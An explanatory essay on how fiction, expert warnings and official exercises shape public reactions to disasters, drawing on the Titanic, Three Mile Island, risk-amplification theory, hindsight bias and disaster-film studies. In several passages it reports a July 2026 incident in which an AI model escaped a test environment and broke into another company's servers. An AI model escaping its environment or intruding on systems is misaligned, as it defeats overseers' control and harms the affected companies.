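# Cultural priming by fiction and prior warnings before a disaster strikes

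## What does it mean for a disaster to have been foretold?

A disaster was foretold if somebody publicly described its main features before it happened, whether in fiction, an expert warning or an official exercise. *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood thriller about a near-meltdown at a nuclear plant, opened on 16 March 1979, twelve days before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, according to WHYY's *Three Mile Island accident was eerily foreshadowed by a Hollywood blockbuster*. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Associated Press reported the incident under the label "Skynet Day", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, in a story ABC7 ran as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). In both cases the public knew a story of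 this kind before it knew the facts. That may affect how people understand an event, whom they blame, whom they believe afterwards and whether governments act. Or the earlier story may make little difference, and people may notice it only because the coincidence is striking.

### Stories, warnings and exercises

People describe disasters in advance for different reasons. Novelists and film-makers want an audience, and they gain from a vivid story whether or not the disaster happens. They can describe a ship or a control room in exact detail without saying how likely an accident is. Some of them do mean to warn. In a story carried by ABC7, AP reporters write that Kathryn Bigelow tried to do so with *A House of Dynamite*, her 2025 film about nuclear weapons, but they think it unlikely that James Cameron meant *The Terminator* as a warning.

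An expert warning comes from someone who claims knowledge of the hazard. It usually names a mechanism and often a remedy, but seldom a date. The British Government's *Loss of the Steamship "Titanic"* (1912) quotes an example from 1886. Three officers of the Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated British shipping, reported that the law allowed a steamer with 1,200 people aboard to sail with boats for 216. They wanted the number of boats doubled and enough collapsible boats and rafts added to hold everyone. Experts also have an interest in how their warnings are received, since they can gain standing or a budget from a warning and lose credibility if nothing happens.

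In an official exercise, an agency describes an imaginary emergency and has its own staff respond to it. The scenario may specify the hour and the county so that participants have something to act on, but the agency intends it as a test of plans, not a forecast. The agency can become better prepared and perhaps gain an argument for more money. If the imagined emergency later happens, the exercise is also a dated record that the authorities had considered it.

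The categories of fiction and warning overlap. Mental Floss' *The Novel That (Seemingly) Predicted the 'Titanic' Disaster* recounts that the journalist W. T. Stead, who later died on the Titanic, published a short story in 1886 about a sinking liner with too few lifeboats. He added a note telling readers that this would happen if liners went to sea short of boats.

### Priming, frames and focusing events

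*Priming* is the effect that earlier exposure to an idea has on how readily people use it to interpret a later event. Someone who has just watched a film about a reactor accident will probably think of a meltdown sooner on hearing that a real plant has a fault, even if that isn't what is happening.

A *frame* is a ready-made account of what an event is about, who caused it and what should follow. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) describes a "failure frame" that some political actors use after a disaster. They argue that the event proves a policy failed, and that the policy they already favoured would have prevented or reduced the harm. Frames have practical consequences because the way people define a problem narrows the solutions they will consider, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *During Disaster*.

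The term *focusing event* comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes his view of policymaking as three independent streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals waiting to be used, and politics (the national mood, interest groups and the party in power). Change becomes possible when the three streams join for a short time. Statistics alone often fail to bring this about. Kingdon thought problems need a push, which can come from a disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

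Birkland later narrowed this to something researchers could measure. He defined a *potential focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, concentrates that harm on a place or a community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He called it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get.

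Kingdon's remarks on symbols are the most relevant to foretold disasters. He argued that a symbol catches on because the issue is already in people's minds, and that it strengthens a concern more than it starts one. Birkland adds that large events themselves become symbols, and that people give them whatever meaning suits their aims. When fiction has already depicted such an event, a symbol is available before it happens.

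Being foretold can also reduce an event's influence. DeLeo and colleagues note that events have more influence when they are sudden and officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen them, since this lets officials blame chance rather than human failing. A published warning makes that claim much harder to sustain.

### Four ways to read a foretold event

In *amplification*, people who already know the story may react more strongly to an accident than its physical harm alone would lead them to. A small accident looks to them like the start of the catastrophe in the story, and they respond partly to how the story ends.

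An event's resemblance to an earlier story or warning can also lead to *dismissal*, in which people recognise the plot and conclude that the event is exaggerated, staged or unimportant. If the earlier description came from someone selling a product or promoting a cause, people may take the event for more promotion.

In *vindication*, people who warned of a disaster gain credibility because their warnings seem to have come true, and whoever ignored them is blamed. This depends less on how vivid the warning was than on a record of who told whom, and when. In *suspicion of foreknowledge*, people take the same record as evidence that its authors planned the disaster or knew it was coming, because they described it so well. Official exercises seem especially likely to attract this suspicion, since their authors hold real power and have written the scenario down.

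Someone can hold more than one of these readings at once. Amplification and dismissal are about the size of the event, while vindication and suspicion are about the character of the person who described it, so someone can think an accident overblown and still suspect the people who rehearsed it. In the AP story, some researchers saw the July 2026 break-in as a "told-you-so moment", while others took it as an argument for better defensive engineering. Some of this disagreement is deliberate. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after natural disasters and industrial accidents, interest groups often work to expand an issue or to contain it.

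### The Titan and the Titanic

In 1898 Morgan Robertson, a former merchant sailor, published the novella *Futility*, later retitled *The Wreck of the Titan*. In it, a huge, supposedly unsinkable liner with too few lifeboats strikes an iceberg in the North Atlantic. The Titanic sank in much the same way fourteen years later. The early rows of the table below list the similarities that made the novella famous.

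| | Titan (fiction) | Titanic (1912) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 800 feet | 882.5 feet |
| Propellers | Three | Three |
| Month | April | April |
| Speed at collision | 25 knots | 22.5 knots |
| Lifeboats | 24, for 500 people | 20, for 1,178 people |
| Voyage | Third return trip, New York to Liverpool | Maiden voyage, Southampton to New York |
| Weather | Fog | Clear |
| Collision | Ran up a shelf of ice and fell on her side | Glancing blow along the starboard side |
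| People aboard | Nearly 3,000, a full ship | 2,201, with room for 3,547 |
| Survivors | 13 | 711 |

Retellings tend to make Robertson's story seem closer to the Titanic disaster than it is. Time's *Author 'Predicts' Titanic Sinking, 14 Years Earlier* listed name, size, date, speed and safety as similarities, and put both sinkings in mid-April, although Robertson gives no day. Mental Floss says the Titan grazed the iceberg on her starboard side, which is closer to the Titanic's collision than to the one in the book. Retellings also mostly leave out the rest of the plot. Hind's *Premonitions of the Titanic Disaster* quotes a 2021 book by Terry Keefe, who points out that the sinking comes just over a third of the way through a story of love and money, in which the liner has already cut a sailing ship in half and the hero later kills a polar bear with a penknife. When Robertson revised his figures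 for the 1912 reissue, he made the match worse by raising the Titan's displacement from 45,000 tons to 70,000. The Titanic's was about 52,000.

Much of what still matches was public knowledge in the 1890s. In April 1897 a trade paper, *The Practical Engineer*, announced that the White Star Line had ordered a steamer 704 feet long, with three screws and a speed of 27 knots. White Star already had a *Britannic*, a *Teutonic* and a *Majestic*, so *Titanic* was a reasonable guess. Ships had been hitting ice off Newfoundland every few years, often in April; the French brig *Vaillant* sank after hitting ice there in April 1897, with 78 deaths. Mental Floss cites the historian Walter Lord's count that 33 of the 39 British liners above 10,000 tons in 1912 lacked lifeboat space for everyone aboard. Robertson wrote that the Titan carried only as many lifeboats as the law required, which was how owners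 equipped large ships.

The officers had made the same complaint in 1886. Parliament did tighten the law, but the lifeboat scale that the Board of Trade used from 1894 stopped rising at 10,000 tons, and the Board did not extend it as owners built larger ships, up to the 46,328-ton Titanic. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser for most of that time, told the British Government inquiry that he had found Atlantic travel the safest in the world and saw no reason to interfere with a clean record. Lord Mersey, who presided, saw much force in this argument but held that it did not justify the delay in revising the scale.

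In 1912 an official court vindicated the old warnings while some newspapers marvelled at fiction. A second story, "The White Ghost of Disaster" by Thornton Jenkins Hains, featured an 800-foot liner and an iceberg off Newfoundland, and had reached newsstands a week before the sinking. Smithsonian Magazine's *Twice Accused of Murder, This Writer Later Foresaw the Sinking* reports that the *San Francisco Call* ran the headline "Fiction Story Seems Uncanny", an advertisement credited Hains with "the shivery powers of a seer", and one newspaper writer accused him of copying Robertson. Robertson wrote to a reader that he had had "no idea of being a prophet", but suggested that creative people tap a "subliminal realm of unknown facts".

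### The selection problem

Writers imagine many disasters, few of which happen, and readers remember the stories that resemble real events and forget nearly all the others. An invented example shows how such matches can arise without foresight. Suppose writers publish 1,000 disaster stories, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of closely resembling a real disaster within twenty years. The expected number of matches is 1,000 × 1/500 = 2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (499/500)^1000, or about 86 per cent.

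Robertson wrote more than 200 stories. Nothing suggests that *Futility* made more of an impression than the rest when it first appeared, and the Library of Congress (2012) notes that very few copies of the 1898 edition still exist. The book came back into print because of the disaster. Hains's story also closely matches the shipwreck, and two such matches are better evidence that liners and icebergs were a common subject than that both men foresaw the disaster.

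Selection also happens after the event, when people come forward with premonitions they had not published. Keefe examined 201 alleged premonitions of the Titanic's loss reported by the five main writers on the subject. He found almost no agreement among the writers about which cases were most convincing, and he thought the wish for attention afterwards was enough to make some people deceive themselves.

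Experts also warn of many things that never happen, and those warnings have to be counted too. But a warning usually comes with reasons that others can check in advance. The officers of 1886 were right that boats for 216 people would not hold 1,200, whether or not a liner ever sank.

### What a fair test needs

Amplification means a reaction larger than the harm alone would have produced. Nobody can observe how people would have reacted to the harm alone, so researchers have to estimate it from accidents of similar size, suddenness and type that no well-known story preceded. Without that comparison, a large reaction to a foretold disaster may only show that people react strongly to disasters.

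Political scientists have some of the tools to measure whether foretold disasters attract unusual amounts of attention. DeLeo and colleagues used the number of cases in several epidemics to model how often the *New York Times* and members of Congress mentioned emerging diseases between 1995 and 2020. A model like this can estimate how much attention a given amount of harm usually attracts. If foretold events attracted more, that would be a first sign of amplification, while a shortfall would point to dismissal. Either result would be preliminary, because the amount of attention doesn't show what people are saying about the event. Birkland concedes that his own early models left this out and counted deaths, damage and the size of the agenda.

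Finding comparison cases, meaning disasters that no story anticipated, is harder than running the model. Novelists and screenwriters have covered most kinds of disaster, so in practice "no story" means no famous story. Popular stories also tend to be about dangers people already fear, and that fear could explain both a film's success and the strong reaction to a disaster, even if the film had no effect. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a useful check because no blockbuster had prepared the public for it, yet it broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland attributes the attention largely to pictures of oiled animals in the Alaskan wilderness, which news broadcasters could by then transmit nationwide in real time.

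## How can an earlier story or warning change the way an event is read?

Most people who hear of an accident at a reactor or an AI company know little about nuclear power or AI. They judge the accident by what they can remember or imagine and by how other people interpret the news, and a well-known film or warning can affect both. Once they know the outcome, the warnings that came true seem more obvious than they were at the time.

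### Availability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described a shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone guessing the local divorce rate thinks of divorces among friends, and someone wondering whether a politician will lose an election imagines ways the politician could lose support. This usually works fairly well, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

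In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as with K first. But people can list words by their first letter much more easily than by their third. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that first place was twice as common. The bias remained when the researchers offered payments for accuracy in another version.

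People make the same mistake with examples they have to imagine. A group of ten can form 45 different committees of two and 45 of eight, because each choice of two members leaves a different eight. But pairs are easier to picture, and people in another study thought there were more of the small committees. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgement under uncertainty*, also applied availability to whole scenarios, which people use to judge how plausible a development is.

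A disaster film shows viewers a scenario of this kind. Since an invented example can come to mind as easily as a remembered one, a film could raise a viewer's estimate of a danger without adding any evidence about it. The studies of letters and committees make this plausible but did not test it.

### Signal value

People also react to an accident as a sign of what may happen in the future. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) calls this the accident's *signal value*, an idea it draws from *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987). A train wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand how trains crash. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the technology and that worse may follow.

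Events without casualties can also serve as signals. People may infer that managers are hiding something when a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, or that experts don't understand a hazard when scientists argue about it. Even a reassuring announcement that a contaminant in the water carries a very low risk compared with others can lead some listeners to conclude that managers don't care about the people it will harm.

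An earlier story can raise an accident's signal value by showing viewers what could happen next, even if it doesn't help them understand the machinery. An expert warning is more likely to change what people conclude about those in charge. If engineers had described the same fault years earlier, the accident suggests that managers knew about it and did nothing, which is a reason to worry about every other plant they run.

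### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson and colleagues built a larger framework around these ideas to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have very large social effects. Their main example was Three Mile Island. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released there, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and brought stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power.

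In the framework, an event or a report of one sends out signals. Few people experience a reactor accident directly, so most receive the signals through "amplification stations" (scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups, friends). Each station drops some of the information, strengthens or weakens the rest, and passes on a new message. The message may contain a fact (a plant emits so many milligrams of a pollutant a day), an inference (this threatens health), a value judgement (this is more than the law allows) and symbols such as "big business".

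Four features of information affect how strongly people react to it: how much of it there is, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its symbols bring to mind. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days increased public fear around the world. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful single way to change a message. Fiction probably has its most direct effect through such symbols. When the Associated Press used the label "Skynet Day" in July 2026, it linked a security incident to a fictional killer computer.

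In the next stage, people interpret what they have heard. They use shortcuts such as availability, apply their own values, consider what the event signals, and compare their views with friends and colleagues. Once social groups are in conflict over a risk, people tend to interpret new information according to the side they are already on. Some places and technologies acquire a stigma, and people avoid them.

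These reactions lower sales and property values, raise insurance costs, bring new regulations, and create distrust of other technologies. People then react to these effects, and the consequences spread further. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter. A reaction can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation.

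The same process can weaken a reaction. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation. Their examples are radon in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which kill people without causing much alarm. Attenuation is broader than dismissal because it can happen without any resemblance to a story or a sales pitch.

### Objections to the framework

Critics have asked what baseline the reaction is amplified from. According to the James Hutton Institute's account of an early objection by the sociologist Arie Rip, the framework has no benchmark for a reasonable amount of concern, so calling a reaction excessive is only an opinion. Steve Rayner argued that the framework treats the experts' assessment as correct and everything the public does with it as distortion. The 1988 paper explicitly rejects any division into "true" and "distorted" risk. But it also identifies its puzzling cases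 as those that experts had rated minor, which makes the experts' rating the baseline in practice.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing foretold disasters with similar ones that no famous story preceded. That way, they don't have to decide how worried people should have been.

A second complaint is that nobody can test the framework, because it allows for reactions that either grow or shrink and so can fit almost any outcome after the fact. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, accept that it is not a predictive theory and defend it as a way to organise evidence and find hypotheses. They describe a study of the US opioid crisis in which the framework helped researchers make sense of the muted public response before 2011, but they could not use it to judge whether society had responded appropriately.

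Parts of the framework can be tested, however, if researchers start collecting data early enough. In *The media and genetically modified foods*, Frewer, Miles and Marsh measured British attitudes before, during and after a surge of critical coverage in spring 1999. People thought the foods riskier as coverage increased and less risky as it declined, much as the framework implies. Their view of the benefits did not recover in the same way. Their trust in regulators did not change. A survey limited to perceived risk would have missed the lasting change in how people saw the benefits.

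The original framework also portrayed the public as rather passive. HSE's *Social amplification of risk* (2001), which studied British news from the first half of 1999, found that people weigh what they read and see against personal experience and other sources. Social media have since made the path from event to audience harder to trace. The 2022 review cites an experiment in which risk information became shorter and less accurate as it passed along a chain of ten people. It also cites work showing that social media can amplify a risk for one audience while attenuating it for another. An average across both audiences could show almost no reaction.

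### Hindsight bias

After a disaster, people look back at the warnings already knowing which came true. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments that measured this bias.

In Fischhoff's first experiment, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. The events were a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two psychotherapy cases. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group did not learn how the event had ended. Each of the other four read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable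 each outcome had been, given the passage, and rated how relevant each fact in it was.

Across different passages and groups of students, Fischhoff made 24 comparisons between readers who had been told an outcome and readers who had not. In all 24, the readers who believed the outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. English-speaking readers who did not know the result of the Gurkha war gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent.

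The ending readers were given also changed which facts they thought mattered. The passage says that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those given no ending.

Some of this could be reasonable, since people can learn from finding out how something ended. Fischhoff's other two experiments tested whether they could set that knowledge aside. He asked new groups to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, it was 8.7 points. People could not ignore what they knew, and they overestimated how well others had foreseen the outcome.

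After a disaster, an old warning looks like the fact that mattered, though beforehand it was one of many, most of which pointed nowhere or in other directions. Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his experiments. She had shown how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that were "buried in noise" before the attack.

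In the first experiment, believing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. At that rate, someone who would have given a warning a 30 per cent chance of coming true (odds of 3 to 7) would think, after it came true, that it had deserved about 46 per cent (6 to 7).

Courts may make the same error. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison over their failure to warn the city of L'Aquila of an earthquake that killed about 300 people. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, think that hindsight led the court to overestimate what the group could have known. Appeal judges later overturned most of the convictions. The case illustrates the error but does not prove that it occurred, because nobody put the same evidence to judges who did not know about the earthquake.

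FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, with mixed results. A 2021 study of 890 people repeated the second experiment and found a clear effect, with average judgements 0.6 standard deviations apart. The other two studies, from 2024 and 2025, found no effect; both also looked at symptoms of depression, and they may not be independent of each other. The bias is probably real, but its size in any given case is less certain than Fischhoff's 24 out of 24 suggests.

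### How far should one report change a belief?

A worked example can separate some of these effects. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a listener gives 30 per cent to the claim "these systems are dangerous", and a company then reports that its own model has escaped from a test. How far the listener should move depends on the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of such a report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule for updating, known as Bayes' rule, is simplest in odds:

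odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A listener who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real puts the odds at 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the listener also thinks a company would have a 50 per cent chance of making such a report when the danger is real and a 10 per cent chance when it is not, hearing the report multiplies those odds by 5. The odds rise to 2.14, which is a belief of 68 per cent.

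Suppose the listener suspects publicity, as some people did when OpenAI described the July 2026 incident. A company that wants to advertise how powerful its models are might report an escape even if they were harmless. The listener still sees a 50 per cent chance of such a report if the danger is real, but raises the chance of one if it is not from 10 to 40 per cent. The ratio falls to 1.25, and the belief rises only to 35 per cent. A history of false alarms could lower the ratio similarly, which is one explanation of the cry-wolf effect.

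| Listener (invented numbers) | Belief before | News | Ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 30% | Company's report | 5 | 68% |
| Suspicious | 30% | Company's report | 1.25 | 35% |
| Suspicious, later | 35% | Victim's confirmation | 10 | 84% |
| Already convinced | 90% | Company's report | 5 | 98% |

The suspicious listener changes her mind when the company whose servers the model broke into confirms the attack. The victim gains little from advertising another company's product, so its statement has a ratio of 10 in the example and raises her estimate from 35 to 84 per cent. Kasperson and colleagues noted that people tend to believe a factual statement more when different sources repeat it. But the confirmation has to add something, such as the victim's own records, because the ratio should be close to 1 if it only repeats what the first company said.

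The same report, with the same ratio of 5, takes a listener who starts at 90 per cent to 98 per cent. The odds change by as much as they did for the trusting listener, and the remaining doubt shrinks from 10 per cent to about 2, but the gain is only 8 percentage points because this listener started near the ceiling of 100 per cent.

A poll can therefore stay flat either because people dismiss a report or because they were already convinced. Suppose a pollster asks whether AI is dangerous, and people say yes if they think it more than 50 per cent likely. The suspicious listener largely dismisses the company's report and says no both before and after it. The convinced listener accepts the report in full but was already saying yes. To tell them apart, the pollster could ask how sure people are and whether they believe the report, or repeat the poll after the victim's confirmation. By then the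 suspicious listener has switched to yes, while the convinced one's belief has risen only from 98 per cent to just under 100.

An earlier story can weaken people's response to an event in two ways. If films and warnings have already made many people 90 per cent sure of the danger, the event can add little to their confidence. If they have taught others to recognise a plot or a sales pitch, those people will treat a report of the event as weak evidence. Strictly, a film should hardly count as evidence, since a studio would make a thriller about dangerous machines whether or not real ones were dangerous. Films may still change viewers' opinions, because people tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic).

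The model leaves out emotion, which can raise or lower concern about a risk. The 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues cites one study in which emotional responses on Facebook amplified people's sense of risk, and another in which people under stress reported less concern and played the risk down to others.

It also treats each listener as if she were alone. But people check their interpretations against those of their friends and political allies, and a group that has settled on a reading tends to resist conflicting information. Two people with the same starting belief and the same news may then reach very different conclusions, because agreeing with the report would strain one person's relationships more than the other's.

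Finally, the calculation assumes that people hear all the evidence, but they take in only a fraction of the news, and a dramatic first report may get far more coverage than a later confirmation. If the confirmation never reaches the suspicious listener, her estimate stays at 35 per cent.

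## Does disaster fiction change what people believe about real risks?

Researchers have studied the effects of disaster films on viewers since 1983. They have found that these films can make people think and worry more about a danger, but don't always make them believe it is more likely. If vivid examples do make a danger seem more likely, a film seen by millions ought to affect public opinion, but any effect on a whole country is hard to detect.

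### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and its aftermath. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) put the audience at over 80 million, a little more than a third of the population. Many people expected the film to turn the public against the arms race. The researchers telephoned random samples of Americans that evening, some before the broadcast and some after, and did not find the expected shift in attitudes. Other news had little time to influence the answers, but viewers also had no time to discuss the film.

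*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports on households surveyed two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. The researchers asked how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. They thought reports of the opinion polls had given a misleading impression of the film's impact. People thought about nuclear war more than before, but their views on policy changed little. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman had published a similar finding in the *Journal of Politics* in 1985.

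The change in how much people thought about nuclear war matters more for priming than the lack of change in their policy views. Someone can think of nuclear war more readily without wanting fewer missiles. The film may therefore have affected how viewers would interpret a later nuclear alarm, but the surveys could not show this because they measured only reactions to the film.

Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when *The Day After* aired. Someone who compared polls taken as far apart as 1982 and 1984 might therefore mistakenly conclude that the film had reassured people.

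A film can also affect policy through one powerful viewer. President Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* before the public did. Craig (2023), in a paper also titled *The Day After*, argues that the film was among the events of autumn 1983 that led Reagan to reverse his Cold War rhetoric and policy. The film's effect is hard to separate from that of the other events, such as a Soviet fighter shooting down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard that September. Even if Craig is right, the film influenced policy here without first changing public opinion.

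### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* reached cinemas in late May 2004. In the film, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and a new ice age follows almost at once. Many climate scientists feared that the film would trivialise their subject, while some environmental activists hoped it would win support. The National Science Foundation (2004), which funded an American study of the film, noted in its grant summary that there were many anecdotes about the influence of films such as *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome*, but that nobody had yet tested how cinema films affect public perceptions of risk.

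Three teams did so that summer. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed national samples of Americans a week before the film's release and again four weeks later, adding extra people who had seen the film to the second survey. In a later account, *The Day After Tomorrow*, he mentions a third survey four months on. Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned filmgoers before and after the film at a cinema in Norwich, England, for *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006). Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz did the same at cinemas in six German cities for *Double Impact* (2004).

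| Study | Comparison | Worry about climate change | Perceived likelihood | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiserowitz, United States | Viewers with non-viewers | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers | Over 80% of viewers expected more intense weather, 72% of non-viewers | National survey after four months |
| Lowe and colleagues, Norwich | 301 people before and after | Rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 (in own lifetime) | Focus groups of 11 people in all after a month |
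| Reusswig and colleagues, Germany | 1,118 people before and after | No change in fear | "Very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% | 101 people by telephone after about four weeks |

The rise in concern in Norwich was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Sixty-one per cent of the audience gave the same answer before and after the film, 26 per cent gave a higher one and 12 per cent a lower one. Many were already near the top of the scale, so their answers could not rise much. The audience's concern about radioactive waste and the loss of biodiversity also rose, though the film was about neither, while concern about terrorism and poverty hardly changed. The film seems to have made people uneasy about the environment in general.

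Yet the same people thought they were less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes than they had two hours earlier. In Germany the loss of certainty was much greater. Of the 461 people who called climate change "very probable" beforehand, 230 called it "rather probable" afterwards. Only 63 moved from "rather" to "very". The share who thought it improbable rose slightly, from 9 to 11 per cent, so most of those who changed their minds still thought it probable but were less sure.

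Reusswig and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest, while admitting this is speculative, that the audience had expected climate change to be slow and warm. The film showed something fast and freezing, and viewers transferred their doubts about the ice age to climate change itself. Even so, only about a tenth of the audience thought the film was pure fiction, and around 80 per cent thought it exaggerated something scientifically sound. One member of the Norwich focus groups complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

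This is a problem for the simplest version of the availability argument, in which a more vivid scenario always seems more likely. Viewers also judge whether the scenario is believable, so a film that attaches an absurd ending to a real hazard can make them doubt the hazard even while helping them picture it.

People's willingness to act did not fall along with their estimates of probability. When asked for the film's main message, 82 per cent of the German audience chose a call to save the climate, and about 10 per cent chose the view that nothing could be done. The share who considered climate measures expensive but necessary and affordable rose from 62 to 71 per cent, partly because some people who had previously thought the measures not very expensive joined this group. In Norwich, 44 per cent said they would try to do more than they already did.

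There is little evidence on how long these effects lasted. Of the 99 German filmgoers who answered the probability question all three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 immediately afterwards and 33 about four weeks later. Most of the drop therefore persisted, although these people had volunteered for another interview. In the Norwich focus groups, people recalled worrying at first and then getting on with their lives. Several said the film had prompted them to find out what they could do, and the most common result was more recycling.

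Neither European team had a control group. Reusswig and colleagues say they lacked the time and money for one. Few other influences could have changed people's answers between entering the cinema and leaving it two hours later, so the lack of a control group matters more for the answers they gave a month later, which weather, news and conversation could all have affected.

### From viewers to the nation

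The American results look more favourable to the film's makers. Viewers were more concerned than non-viewers, more supportive of climate policy and more likely to think that warming could cause an ice age. Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale".

But only about 10 per cent of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Suppose the film caused the whole gap of 11 percentage points in concern between viewers and non-viewers. Concern in the nation would then have risen by

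0.10 × 11 = 1.1 percentage points

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would probably miss such a change. *The Day After* reached over a third of the population in one evening, and an effect of the same size on its viewers would have moved national opinion by nearly 4 points. Even a shift that large would be hard to establish by comparing two ordinary polls.

The 11-point gap may also exaggerate the film's effect on its viewers, because people choose which films to see. In the American figures, about 73 per cent of the population was concerned about global warming. If 11.4 per cent of the concerned and 6.3 per cent of the unconcerned had seen the film, and it had changed nobody's mind, 83 per cent of viewers and 72 per cent of non-viewers would still have been concerned. Leiserowitz found differences even after adjusting for demographic and political factors.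 The adjustment removes some of the problem, but people of the same age and party can still differ in how interested they are in the climate.

Interest in the subject seems to have drawn more people in some places than in others. Among the German filmgoers, 36 per cent gave an interest in climate as one of their reasons for coming. In Norwich only 5 per cent mentioned an interest in climate or environmental films, while 74 per cent said they had liked the trailer. A disaster film can draw in people who would not choose a documentary on the same subject. Openly political or religious films seem less likely to attract people who are not already interested. Big Think cites studies in which *The Passion of the Christ* attracted people who were already strongly religious and strengthened their beliefs without converting many others.

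Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also miss part of a film's influence, since people who never buy a ticket still see the trailers and news coverage. Philip Hart and Leiserowitz counted visits to six websites about global warming in spring 2004. According to Leiserowitz, traffic was higher than usual from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after. Publicity must have caused at least the first part of the increase, because it began before the public could see the film. If publicity raised concern equally in both groups, comparing them would not reveal the effect.

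### Experiments that assign the story

Researchers can deal with self-selection by choosing at random who sees or reads a story. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including interest in the subject.

In experiments published in 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied *transportation*, a reader's absorption in a story. Their best-known text describes a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers expressed beliefs closer to those the story implied, and labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. But absorption is partly a trait of the reader, so this link is weaker evidence that stories change beliefs than a comparison between randomly assigned stories. Kenneth Mulligan and Philip Habel made such a comparison in 2011 with *The Cider House Rules*, a film that presents a sympathetic case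 for an abortion after incest. Viewers became more supportive of legal abortion in that situation.

Fiction can affect beliefs other than the ones people expect. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) report three experiments in which dystopian stories like *The Hunger Games* made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no evidence for the common view that such stories make people distrust politics and feel powerless. After a foretold disaster, fiction might likewise change whom people blame, or what they consider a justified response, without changing how dangerous they think the technology is.

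Stories about machines can also make an unfamiliar technology easier to understand, not only more frightening. Appel and colleagues showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a control film. The first group had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards, which was associated with a stronger link between such robots and their sense of themselves.

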